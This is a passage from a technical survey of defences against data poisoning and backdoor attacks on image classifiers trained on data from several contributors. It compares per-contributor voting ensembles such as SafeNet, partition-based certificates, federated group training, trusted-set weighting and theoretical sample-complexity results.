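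The tags allow other responses that the studies above did not test, such as filtering pseudo-labels by contributor. Before a network trains on its guess for one of E's pictures, the company could check the guess against a network trained without any of E's pictures. This might catch Carlini's attack, because the second network would not have seen the chain and would probably recognise the stop sign. The company would have to train extra networks that each leave out one contributor. The filter would not stop the faint pattern, because those pseudo-labels are correct and both networks would agree on them.

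The company could also cap each contributor's share of the unlabelled pool. But the attacks worked with 0.1% or 0.2% of the data, so an effective cap would have to be lower than that. With five contributors and a cap of 0.1% of the original 10,000 images, the whole unlabelled pool would be 50 images. A looser cap could even help an attacker who submits too many poisoned images, by reducing them to a more effective number. Caps make more sense with thousands of contributors, if the company can prevent one person from opening many accounts.

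The surest response is to stop sharing contributors' images, as some ensembles do, so that E's images reach only E's network. Each network would then have less training data, which would hurt small contributors' networks most. The company could make up some of the loss by taking its own photographs and adding them to the shared pool without labels.

As a compromise, each network could receive unlabelled pictures from just one other contributor, with the contributors arranged in a ring so that A's pictures go to B's network, B's to C's, and so on round to A. E's pictures would reach only E's network and A's, and the other three networks could outvote those two if they agreed. But two colluding contributors would reach at least three networks, enough to win the vote.

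## Voting among data owners' models, with a proof of robustness

If each model is trained on only one contributor's images and labels, E can change at most one of the five votes, whatever trigger E uses and however many images E poisons. A faint pattern that could otherwise spread through shared images affects only E's model. Each model has less data to learn from, but the company can certify each answer by proving how many malicious contributors it would withstand.

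*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) presents such an ensemble for organisations that want to train a classifier together but can't share their data with each other, often for legal reasons.

### How SafeNet trains and filters the models

Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several servers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Each owner splits every number into random-looking shares, one for each server, and the servers calculate with the shares.

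Owners can use these methods to train one joint model, but no server then holds a readable image, so nobody can check the pooled images for yellow squares or false labels. The servers could in principle run a poison detector on the shares, but that would take a lot of computation, and even ordinary training is slow. With four servers, a small network for pictures of clothes took 23 minutes for each pass through the data.

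SafeNet moves the training out of the shared computation:

1. Each owner sets aside a random tenth of its examples for validation and trains a model on the rest, using its own computers.
2. The owner splits the finished model and the validation examples into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers pool the validation examples, an equal number from each owner, and measure every model's accuracy on them.
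4. They drop any model whose accuracy is not above a threshold φ.
5. The remaining models vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

A malicious owner can submit any model, not only one trained on poisoned data. This gives the owner more freedom than a contributor who only supplies images, but the owner still has only one vote.

The filter catches obvious attacks. Suppose the sign company sets φ at 30%, and E has patched all 1,000 of its images and labelled them "80 km/h". E's model then classifies every image as "80 km/h". This is correct for all of E's fifth of the validation set, where every label is "80 km/h", and for 4% of the rest. The model therefore scores about 23%, below the threshold, and the servers drop it. An honest model that reads 94% of signs correctly still scores about 76%, even though its predictions differ from nearly all of E's labels. If E poisons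 only 15 images, however, E's model scores about as well as the others and stays in the vote.

The filter also depends on most owners being honest, because they supply the examples it uses. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for a form of federated learning, has a similar limit. It checks participants against a reference drawn from the participants themselves, and the check failed once the attacker controlled half of the network, as did every other method in the comparison.

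The sign company holds all its images in readable form, so it does not need the cryptography. It can train the five models itself, look for poison with ordinary methods, and use the same vote and proof.

### How many owners it takes to change an answer

Suppose class y gets c₁ votes for some image and the runner-up gets c₂. A malicious owner does the most damage by moving one vote from y to the runner-up. This lowers the first count by one and raises the second by one, so the margin between them shrinks by two. After t owners have done the same, the margin is

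c₁ − c₂ − 2t.

Class y still wins if this is above zero. The largest number of malicious owners that certainly cannot change the answer is therefore

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take 20 owners who vote 14 to 6. The margin is 8, so the certificate is 3. Three malicious owners could at most make the vote 11 to 9. A fourth could force a tie at 10 to 10, and a fifth could reverse the result.

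The certificate differs from image to image. With 20 owners it can be at most 9, and only when the vote is unanimous. With the sign company's five contributors, a unanimous answer is safe against two of them, a 4 to 1 answer against one, and a 3 to 2 answer against none.

The argument holds for any trigger, type of network or number of poisoned images, even when the attack has already happened. If a sign gets four votes for "stop" and one for "80 km/h", and at most one contributor is malicious, the answer would also have been "stop" if all five contributors had been honest.

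A certificate shows that poisoning did not decide the vote, but the answer can still be wrong because honest models can make the same mistake. This matters for backdoors because the attacker also alters the test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such a guarantee protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If the yellow square covers the digits on a sign, honest models may misread the sign, and the company would have a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

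The proof also covers only the vote and not the filter, although a malicious owner can influence the filter by supplying validation examples. With five owners, each one controls a fifth of the validation set and can lower another model's score by up to 20 percentage points. If that pushed an honest model below the threshold, one attacker would have removed an honest vote in addition to controlling their own. Chaudhari and colleagues address this separately by giving the number of validation examples needed for all honest models to pass with high probability. The number is 92 in their example, where two of the ten owners are malicious. A company that wanted a strict certificate could skip the filter, since the vote already limits what a bad model can do.

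### Average accuracy with malicious owners

The certificate applies to one image at a time, after the models have voted. Chaudhari and colleagues also give a bound on average accuracy, which owners can calculate before they begin.

Let t of the m owners be malicious, and let each honest model misclassify a new image with probability at most p. In the worst case all t malicious models are wrong, along with about (m − t)p of the honest ones. Wrong votes stay below half, on average, if

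t + (m − t)p < m/2, which means t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

If the honest models' errors are independent of each other, the ensemble is right with probability at least

(1 − ε)(1 − exp(−δ²μ/(2 + δ))),

where μ = (m − t)p, δ = (m − 2t)/(2μ) − 1, and ε is the chance that the filter drops an honest model.

With 20 owners and an error rate of 10%, the first formula allows up to eight malicious owners. Ignoring ε, the second guarantees 96% accuracy against three malicious owners but only 18% against eight. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation under the same assumptions gives 99.9% and 66%. Even so, the first formula gives only the largest number of attackers for which the proof guarantees anything, and a company shouldn't read it as the number that the system handles well.

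The independence assumption is doubtful, because a faded or half-hidden sign is hard for every model. If all the honest models failed on the same 10% of images, accuracy could not exceed 90%, however many owners took part. On the other hand, the bound treats all wrong votes as votes for the same class. With 25 kinds of sign, the wrong votes would often be split, so the right answer could win with fewer than half of the votes.

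The bound may be useless for images that are hard to classify. In SafeNet's test on CIFAR-10, models trained by single owners averaged 54% accuracy. With ten owners, the first formula gives a limit of about 0.75 attackers, so the proof doesn't cover even one.

### Results on digits, clothes and photographs

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with a joint model trained on all the owners' data. Each malicious owner added 100 patched and relabelled images to its clean ones. The table gives results with one malicious owner.

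| Images | Owners | Joint model, clean accuracy | SafeNet, clean accuracy | Joint model, attack success | SafeNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 20 | about 99% | about 99% | 100% | 0% |
| All ten digits | 20 | 89.14% | 88.68% | 100% | 4% |
| Clothes | 10 | 84.07% | 84.36% | 100% | 0% |

The vote therefore lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the 1s and 7s, where the trigger was a single white pixel in the corner, attack success stayed at 0% with up to nine malicious owners out of 20, the most any majority vote could withstand.

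These tests are easy, however. The digit models were logistic regressions and the clothing networks had three hidden layers, so none was a modern image network. Each attack also only tried to get one class misclassified as another, such as T-shirts as trousers, and Chaudhari and colleagues measured success on 100 chosen images.

They also calculated what the worst attacker assumed by the certificate could do. This attacker picks a new set of owners to corrupt for every test image and dictates their votes. For the 1s and 7s, the result was about the same as for the real attacks. With all ten digits and nine malicious owners, the worst attacker could change the outcome of the vote on up to half of the chosen images, because the honest models agreed less often.

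Disagreement also helped attackers who used no trigger and tried to get particular pictures misclassified. One malicious owner in the clothing test failed on every picture that models normally classify with confidence but succeeded on 32% of the hardest ones. Some of those pictures would have been misclassified even without an attack.

For CIFAR-10, the only collection of general photographs in these tests, Chaudhari and colleagues used a variant based on transfer learning. All ten owners start with the same public network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and retrain only its last layer on their own pictures. SafeNet reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 65% for a last layer trained on the combined data, so voting lowered accuracy by about two points. Both figures are well below the 93.40% reached on the same dataset by Dawson and colleagues' ensemble, which trained whole networks and shared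 unlabelled images.

Even against the worst attacker, accuracy was guaranteed to be at least 51.9% with one malicious owner and 39.8% with two. A real attack might do less harm. A company would have to decide whether this guarantee was worth having.

The variant is mainly meant to save time. In the clothing test, running every model inside the secure computation took 26 milliseconds per new picture, compared with 3.5 for a joint model. If the models differ only in their last layer, the servers can run the earlier layers once and use the result for every model. This reduced the delay in the clothing test to 1.62 times that of the joint model, and on CIFAR-10 the extra time was too small to measure.

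Every voter also starts from the same public network. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate holds only if nobody has tampered with that network. If its publisher planted a backdoor that survived the retraining, all ten models could respond to the trigger and vote the same way.

### Owners whose data differ

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the effect of owners holding different mixtures of classes by varying a parameter α, which controls how alike the mixtures are. Most of the experiments used α = 10. At α = 1,000 the owners' data are almost interchangeable. At α = 0.1 an owner may have little besides one or two classes.

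On clothes, accuracy fell as α decreased. The system still resisted attacks reasonably well at α = 1, but the protection broke down at α = 0.1, where the average model scored 17% on the pooled validation data. Honest owners' models agreed so little that a few malicious votes could decide the result.

Chaudhari and colleagues advise against using SafeNet in such cases. They see it as an advantage that owners would find out early, from the validation scores, and could then train a joint model instead. But a single malicious owner backdoored the joint model every time, so the owners with the least similar data would be left without SafeNet's protection.

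The filter further disadvantages specialists. If an honest contributor supplies only one of the 25 kinds of sign, its model labels every image as that sign and scores about 23%, like E's, so the servers drop it too. D's model may pass the filter, but the other four would still outvote it on the rare mountain-road sign.

Differences that come from personal style seem less harmful. Chaudhari and colleagues treated 100 writers from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, as separate data owners. The owners' individual models averaged 54.05% accuracy and the vote reached 79.19%, by far the largest gain in any of the study's tests.

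### Splitting the pool by image

Models can be trained on separate parts of the data and vote without contributor tags. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each image in a pooled dataset to a part using only its pixel values, which they add up and divide by the number of parts, k. The remainder determines the part. Adding or removing one training image therefore affects only one part and one vote.

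The certificate follows from the same argument about the margin, but it counts images:

ρ = ⌊(c₁ − c₂)/2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and c₂ gets an extra vote if the runner-up would win a tie. The answer cannot change if the attacker inserts or deletes at most ρ images in total. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the ensemble was 70.16% accurate, and at least half of the test images were correctly classified with a certificate of nine or more. On German traffic signs, also with 50 parts, accuracy was 89.20% and at least half of the test images were correctly classified with a certificate of 20 or more. These guarantees cover far fewer images than the attacks described earlier use. Turner and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10 used about 75 images, and a contributor who supplies a tenth of that dataset controls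 5,000 images.

Suppose the sign company splits its 10,000 images at random into 50 parts of about 200 each, and E has poisoned all 1,000 of its own. Each part gets about 20 poisoned images, and the chance that any particular part gets none is less than one in a billion. All 50 models therefore train on data that is about 10% poisoned. They probably all learn the yellow square, which makes a vote among them useless. If the company splits the same data by owner instead, only one model trains on the 1,000 poisoned images.

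Splitting the data by image works better against a small amount of poison from several owners. The table shows how many models train on at least one poisoned image.

| Attack | 50 parts, split by image | Five parts, split by owner |
|---|---|---|
| E poisons 1,000 images | 50 of 50 | 1 of 5 |
| E poisons 15 images | at most 15 of 50 | 1 of 5 |
| Three colluders poison 5 images each | at most 15 of 50 | 3 of 5 |

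In the last row, the three colluders have a majority under the split by owner but can't win a clear vote under the split by image. The right split therefore depends on whether the company expects one contributor with a lot of poison or several with a little. With tags, the company can use either split, and it could also train both ensembles and look more closely at any image on which they disagree.

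Levine and Feizi also have a version in which every model trains on all the images without their labels, as in Dawson and colleagues' design. It is much more accurate, at 90.89% on CIFAR-10, but its certificate covers only false labels and holds only if the images are clean.

### Tighter certificates

Several later works get better results from the same vote. They all count training examples or similar items, but some of their ideas would also apply to contributors.

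The basic certificate understates robustness because it treats each test image separately. Suppose three images each get a 3 to 2 vote for the correct class. A, B and C vote correctly on the first, C, D and E on the second, and A, B and D on the third. None of the three answers can be certified separately, since one malicious owner could reverse it. But no owner votes correctly on all three, so one malicious owner can reverse at most two, and a certificate for the whole set can guarantee that at least one answer stays correct. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives such a certificate for Levine and Feizi's method, with one limit on the attacker's changes across all test inputs. The paper is about text, but its reasoning depends only on the votes.

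*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example more than once. In its illustration, each part of the data goes to two neighbouring models, much like the ring of contributors described earlier.

Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, although it often isn't. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate the most damage that false labels can do. The method probably helps less when the data is split by owner, because the attacker may control every label that a model learns from.

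*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) restates the method for data of any kind. Each object that may be poisoned goes to only one part, while objects known to be clean can go to every part. For the sign company, the clean objects could be photographs it took itself. Adding these, with their labels, to all five training sets would not weaken the certificate and would help the smallest contributors most.

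### Grouping many small contributors

Models trained on few images are inaccurate. When Levine and Feizi split their traffic-sign training data into 50 parts, each model had about 18 images per class, and a single model was right 74% of the time. With 100 parts and about nine images per class, that fell to 36%, and the vote reached only 56%. A and E have more images, 90 and 40 of each kind of sign, but a volunteer who sends in ten photographs can't train a useful model.

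Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train each model on a group of contributors instead. They work in federated learning, where contributors are called clients. Each model comes from k clients drawn at random from all n, and the models vote. If m clients are malicious, the share of possible groups with at least one of them is

1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

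where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. In the worst case all those models switch to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice this amount.

If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model is trained on a group of ten, about 18% of the groups include a malicious client, and the winning label needs a lead of 37 percentage points to be guaranteed. Cao and colleagues split handwritten digits among 1,000 clients and trained 500 such models. They could guarantee 88% accuracy with 20 malicious clients, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero with 61. For ordinary federated learning, which trains one shared model, the guaranteed accuracy was zero with a single malicious client.

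A certificate that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples doesn't help here, because a malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes.

Training each model on data from a larger group of contributors makes the models better, but it also lets each attacker affect a larger share of them. If the sign company trained a model on every pair of its five contributors, it would have ten models, four of them trained partly on E's data. A unanimous answer would then be safe against one malicious contributor, compared with two if the company trained one model per contributor.

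Chaudhari and colleagues' certificate is the special case in which each group has one member. On the handwriting of 100 writers, SafeNet had higher guaranteed accuracy than Cao and colleagues' method with groups of two or four. That comparison limited both methods to 100 models so that they would take equally long to classify an image. The limit put Cao and colleagues' method, which uses random groups, at a disadvantage, because they had found that its guarantees improved considerably between 100 and 500 models.

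Random groups overlap, which is why each attacker reaches so many of them. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also tested groups that don't overlap. The server assigns each client to one group by applying a fixed rule to the client's user ID, much as Levine and Feizi do with pixels, so each malicious client affects only one vote. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, this guaranteed 81% accuracy on handwritten digits with 100 malicious clients, well beyond the point where the random groups had failed.

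This looks like the best choice for a company with many small contributors. Suppose 1,000 photographers send in ten pictures each. The company uses contributor tags to sort the photographers into 50 groups of about 20, and trains one model on each group's roughly 200 pictures. If all 50 models agree on an image's label, 24 photographers could not have changed the answer, whatever they submitted. However, the proof treats each tag as a separate contributor, so it would not cover one photographer with 25 accounts.

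## Weighting contributors by comparison with trusted data

Voting leaves each model with less data and lets the majority overrule a contributor who supplies images of a rare sign. A single model trained on everyone's images would avoid both problems if the company could limit the influence of harmful contributors. To find them, the company can photograph some signs itself, label them carefully and check whose data conflicts with this trusted reference set. It can then delete a suspect contribution or give it less weight in training.

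Detectors such as SCR also use trusted examples, but they check one image at a time. Comparing whole contributions can reveal a slight fault present in hundreds of images, but it can miss a serious fault in a few.

### Training with and without each contributor

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed what they believed was the first filter to use records of where training data came from. Such a record might name the sensor, the user account or the version of a device's software. The defender groups the data by one of these and takes each group in turn:

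1. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except this group.
2. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted examples.
3. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, delete the group for good and continue with what remains.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, runs a similar test on one example at a time. Removing a single example from thousands hardly changes a model, so the effect of a bad one is easy to miss. Removing a whole group has a larger effect and takes far less computation. The sign company would need about five extra training runs instead of 10,000.

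Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for defenders with no trusted data. It splits each group at random into a training half and a test half, and judges each group on the test halves of all the *other* groups, because a group's own false labels can make the poisoned model score better. In a small simulation, they drew 200 honest points on a line, with the true boundary between two classes at 0, and added 30 falsely labelled points from one source. The false points moved the learned boundary to 2.84, and removing them from training brought it back to −0.20. But while they remained in the test set, the model trained without them scored only 78%, compared with 82% for the poisoned one. When they were removed from the test set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the filter correctly identified the source. The sign company had the same problem when it tested on images from its own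 pool. A contributor tag solves it by linking a suspect's test examples to its training examples.

The main experiments used the version with trusted data, support vector machines (a classical type of classifier) and attacks meant to make the model useless. In one test, ten honest devices and two malicious ones supplied 120 handwritten 4s and 0s, 20 of them poisoned. The filter helped a great deal with 90 trusted examples and worked almost perfectly with 150. The trusted set was then about as large as the training set, and a company with that many trusted images would hardly need contributors. In a test with 1,000 artificial examples, the filter needed at least 120 trusted ones to help at all and about 280 to detect poisoning almost perfectly.

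The filter can also reduce accuracy. With 50 artificial examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.79% with no defence and 83.43% with the filter. Removing all the poisoned examples and nothing else would have given 93.06%. The filter had probably deleted data from honest devices, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes are harmful when each group is large. With a fifth of the devices compromised, however, the filter raised accuracy from 62.09% to 72.84%.

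This filter is badly suited to backdoors because it tests for lost accuracy on clean examples, which backdoor attackers try to avoid. When E patches all 1,000 of its images, the sign company's model scores 94% on clean signs and would probably score about the same without E's data, so whether the filter removes that data is largely a matter of chance. If E poisons only 15 images, the other 985 are useful, so removing E's data is likely to lower accuracy and the filter keeps it.

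Collusion weakens the comparison further. If two contributors use the same trigger and target label, removing only one of them leaves the backdoor in place. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently, and they leave collusion to later work.

### Measuring disagreement with the trusted set

In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) compare each contributor's data with the trusted set directly, and turn the result into a weight. Let ε̂ᵢ(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on contributor i's data, and ε̂_T(h) its error rate on the trusted set. The discrepancy between the two datasets is

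dᵢ = max over h in H of |ε̂ᵢ(h) − ε̂_T(h)|,

where H is the set of classifiers that the company is prepared to consider, such as all linear ones. The discrepancy is large if even one classifier in H does well on one dataset and badly on the other. If a contributor labels stop signs "80 km/h", a classifier that reads signs correctly has exactly this property.

With two classes, the company can estimate the discrepancy by reversing all of the contributor's labels and training one more classifier on the result combined with the trusted set. If the original labels were correct, the reversed ones contradict the trusted ones, so no classifier in H fits both and the discrepancy is small. If the contributor had already reversed the labels, reversing them again makes them agree with the trusted set, so a classifier can fit both and the discrepancy is close to 1.

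This works only if H is limited. A large neural network could memorise the reversed labels on the contributor's pictures and the correct labels on the trusted ones, so even an honest contributor would get the worst possible score. The method therefore suits simple classifiers, including those that use features from a pretrained network.

Konstantinov and Lampert prove a bound on the error that a weighted model makes on new images like the trusted ones. With high probability, the error is at most the sum of four terms:

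- the error of the best classifier in H
- a term for how easily classifiers in H can fit random labels
- twice the weighted average of the contributors' discrepancies
- a term that grows as fewer examples carry more of the weight.

The weights have little influence on the first two terms, so the method chooses them to keep the other two small. If contributor i supplies mᵢ examples and has weight αᵢ, the company minimises

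Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σᵢ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. It then trains a model to minimise the sum of the contributors' average losses, each multiplied by its weight.

The first part of the objective gives more weight to contributors whose data resembles the trusted set. The second part is smallest when each contributor's weight is proportional to its number of examples, as in ordinary pooling. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. A very large λ leads to ordinary pooling, and a λ near zero puts all the weight on the closest dataset, which is the trusted set itself if the company includes it. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, holding back one part of the trusted set at a time and keeping the value that works best on the parts held back.

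Suppose there are two contributors with 1,000 examples each, λ is 20, and their discrepancies differ by g. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the better contributor the weight

α = ½ (1 + r/√(2 − r²)), where r = g√1000/20,

as long as r is below 1. Above that, the better contributor gets all the weight.

| Gap in discrepancy | Weight of the better contributor | Weight of the worse contributor |
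|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.015 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.64 or more | 1 | 0 |

E's most conspicuous attack, labelling all 1,000 images "80 km/h", would fail here. An accurate classifier's predictions would differ from E's labels on 96% of those images, but from the trusted labels on very few trusted images. The gap between E and an honest contributor would then be around 0.9, and E would get no weight.

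The method can also work when contributors keep their data private. Each contributor could calculate the discrepancy between its own data and a copy of the trusted set, but a malicious one would have an incentive to report a false number. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation inside secure hardware to prevent this.

### Tests on photographs of animals

Konstantinov and Lampert's image experiment used Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The animals have 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as being black, and each attribute served as a separate task. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet turned every photograph into a list of features, which they reduced to 100 numbers. They trained only linear classifiers on these numbers.

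In each run, they divided most of the photographs at random into 60 groups of 500. One group was the trusted set and the other 59 played the part of contributors. They kept the remaining 7,322 photographs for testing. They then corrupted up to 59 of the contributors in one of six ways:

- labelling every image as having the attribute
- shuffling the labels within each contribution
- shuffling the 100 features
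- blurring the images
- turning 30% of the pixels black or white
- swapping red and blue.

Konstantinov and Lampert compared the weighted model with each rival method on 85 tasks under six kinds of corruption, which gives 510 comparisons per rival, each covering 100 runs. They counted a difference as significant only if it was larger than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, which is a strict test. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the weighted model was significantly better.

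| Rival method | 10 corrupted | 30 corrupted | 50 corrupted | 59 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted group only | 505 | 487 | 442 | 0 |
| All data pooled | 115 | 370 | 468 | 484 |
| Median of the separate models' predictions | 47 | 336 | 504 | 499 |
| Geometric median of the separate models | 32 | 338 | 504 | 497 |
| Median of each model parameter | 179 | 432 | 502 | 497 |
| Loss that limits the effect of outliers | 308 | 416 | 455 | 485 |
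| Separate normalisation of each contribution | 107 | 416 | 478 | 482 |

With only two classes, taking the median of the predictions is nearly the same as a majority vote. With ten corrupted contributors, this vote did about as well as weighting in most comparisons. Once more than half of the contributors were corrupted, the medians failed, while the weighted model could still find the honest minority using the trusted set. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as a model trained on the trusted group alone, which is the best possible result in that case. Across all the tests in which every image from a bad contributor was corrupted, the weighted model was significantly worse than a rival only once.

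Weighting also helped when no contributor had corrupted their data. In a test on reviews of 957 Amazon products, the model had to distinguish positive from negative reviews of one product. It was trained on 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others, many of which had little relevance. The weighted model's average error was 28.9%, compared with 31.2% for pooling all the reviews and 30.1% for using the trusted reviews alone.

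The advantage over pooling shrank when the bad contributors also supplied good data. With half of each bad contribution corrupted, the weighted model was significantly better than pooling in at most 241 of the 510 comparisons. With a fifth corrupted, it was significantly better in at most two. This failure is minor if the aim is accuracy, because a little scattered corruption does little harm to a linear model. However, the same amount of poison is more than enough to plant a backdoor, and none of these experiments included a trigger.

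### Why a partly poisoned contribution keeps its weight

Suppose an attacker poisons a share p of its contribution, and the rest looks like the trusted data. Any classifier h then has the error

(1 − p) · (error on clean images) + p · (error on poisoned images)

on the whole contribution. This differs from its error on clean images by at most p. Apart from chance variation, the discrepancy therefore can't exceed p, whatever the trigger and whatever classifier the company uses to look for it.

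If a tenth of the attacker's images have a yellow square and a false label, a correct classifier errs on that tenth, just as it would if an honest but careless contributor had mislabelled one image in ten. In the example with two contributors, the attacker keeps a weight of 0.44, so the poisoned images carry 4.4% of the total training weight instead of 5%. Turner and colleagues' patch attack needed only 0.15% of the dataset. If the attacker poisons 15 images out of 1,000, its weight falls only to 0.49.

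Even a much smaller weight might not stop the backdoor, because learning the false rule still lowers the loss as long as the attacker's weight is above zero.

The company could set λ to 3, so that a gap of 0.1 would reduce the attacker's weight to zero, but the careless contributor would lose all its weight too. The attack also wouldn't lead the company to choose such a low value through cross-validation, which measures accuracy on clean images, and the backdoor doesn't affect that accuracy.

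An honest contributor can have a higher discrepancy than the attacker. Every one of D's pictures has a mark from a scratched lens. Suppose H contains a classifier that reads signs correctly except when it detects this mark. Its error is close to 100% on D's pictures and close to zero on the trusted ones, so D's discrepancy is near 1 and D loses its weight, although all of its labels are correct. E's discrepancy stays at 0.1 or below. Adding trusted pictures taken with D's camera would correct this, as would limiting H to classifiers too simple to detect the mark.

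Comparing data within each label might work better against false labels. E's 15 mislabelled pictures are only 1.5% of its contribution but 27% of its 55 pictures labelled "80 km/h". The predictions of a classifier trained on trusted images would differ from far more of E's "80 km/h" labels than anyone else's. Konstantinov and Lampert didn't test this comparison. An attacker could counter it by sending more genuine pictures of 80 km/h signs or by poisoning only images with true labels.

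### Corrupted examples and corrupted contributors

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) later studied a version of the problem without trusted data in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. They asked when a learning method can come as close as desired to the best possible error, given enough data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical definition of successful learning.

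If an attacker can alter each example in a single pooled dataset with probability α, no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), however many examples it has. This limit has been known since the 1990s, and with α at 10% it is about 11%. It exists because the attacker can make data from one true rule look just like data from a different rule, and more of the same data doesn't help to tell them apart.

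Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if the attacker instead controls a fixed share of contributors, a suitable training method can still approach the best possible error as each contributor supplies more examples. This holds even if the attacker coordinates the contributors it controls, replaces everything they send, and knows both the training method and everyone else's data.

Their method relies on an honest majority of contributors instead of a trusted set. It calculates the discrepancy between every pair of contributors, keeps those whose data is close enough to the data of at least half of the others, and trains an ordinary model on everything they contributed. Since most contributors are honest, anyone who passes must be close to at least one honest contributor, and so can't raise the error by much. Honest contributors with enough examples are close to each other, so they also pass.

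The theorem has four conditions:

- Fewer than half of the contributors are malicious.
- All honest contributors draw their examples independently from the same distribution.
- The number of examples per contributor grows.
- With enough data, every classifier under consideration has nearly the same error on the data as on new examples.

Road photographers hardly meet the second condition, since one may work in a city and another in the mountains. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao showing that when contributors agree about labels but have different kinds of pictures, a defender can reliably learn a separate classifier for each contributor, but not a single one for all of them. For a large network, the fourth condition may require far more images than the company has.

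When k honest contributors supply m examples each, the error above the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(km) + α/√m,

where α is now the share of malicious contributors. The first term is what one would expect from pooling all the honest data, and the second is the cost of the attack. A contributor training alone would have 1/√m. If α is small, honest contributors therefore gain from sharing their data even though some of the others are malicious.

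Another theorem in the same work is the best theoretical argument for keeping contributor tags. If a training method merges all the contributions and ignores where they came from, an attacker who controls a share α of the contributors can, in the worst case, cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5%, however much data there is. With one malicious contributor in five, this bound is about 3%. Even when the attacker is confined to its own contribution, the training method therefore has to use the tags to make learning safe.

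Finding more contributors isn't enough either, because in the worst case the error can exceed α/(8m) no matter how many there are. If 1,000 photographers send ten pictures each and a fixed share of the photographers are malicious, the company has to ask each photographer for more pictures to lower this limit, since recruiting another 1,000 in the same way would leave it unchanged.

All these theorems concern the average error on ordinary images, where triggers rarely appear. Suppose one sign in 100,000 has a yellow square. A network that misreads every such sign and no others has an error of 0.001%. The theorems would rule this out only with an enormous amount of data, so a network can have a very good guarantee and still contain a successful backdoor.

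The filter would also have trouble finding E's 15 poisoned images, which change E's discrepancy by at most 1.5 percentage points. If two honest contributors each supply 1,000 images and a classifier is right 94% of the time, its accuracy on the two contributions will typically differ by about one percentage point by chance alone, and the largest difference over all classifiers will be greater.

Work by Mahloujifar and colleagues in 2019 comes closer to the backdoor problem. In their setting, honest contributors' data can follow different distributions, and an attacker can raise the probability that the trained model has a bad property of the attacker's choice. The increase is at least proportional to the share of contributors the attacker controls. Misreading stop signs that have yellow squares would presumably count as a bad property.

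### One training signal per contributor

A company can also use the tags at every step of training. Each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to change the model's parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so a single extreme one can move the average anywhere. Some defences instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, which a few extreme gradients can't move far.

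Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, found that this gives less protection than it seems to when the data form one pool. Suppose a linear or logistic regression with D parameters is trained on H honest examples and P poisoned ones. If D is at least 169H²/P², attackers can with high probability choose poisoned examples that make training converge to any model they want. This holds even if the defender uses the geometric median or limits the length of each gradient. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, such a model is vulnerable if it has more than about 1.7 million parameters.

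In a model with a large number of parameters, D, the gradient of an honest example is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so each honest example moves it only slightly in that direction. An attacker can choose examples whose gradients all point the same way, which makes each one roughly √D times as effective as an honest one.

The proof assumes idealised features spread evenly in all directions and needs about 45 million honest examples even for the smallest models it covers, which have 1,024 parameters. Hoang found the same pattern in experiments on smaller datasets of handwritten digits and clothes. With at most one poisoned gradient for every 100 honest ones, the model's loss on new images first fell and then rose sharply as the model grew. The attacker in these tests supplied harmful gradients instead of images, and aimed to cause general damage rather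 than plant a backdoor.

To reduce the danger, Hoang recommends what he calls source-based learning. The company averages the gradients within each contribution, then combines the resulting gradients, one per contributor, with the geometric median. E supplies one of the five gradients whether it poisons 15 images or 15,000. As with voting, security then depends on the share of malicious contributors rather than the amount of poisoned data.

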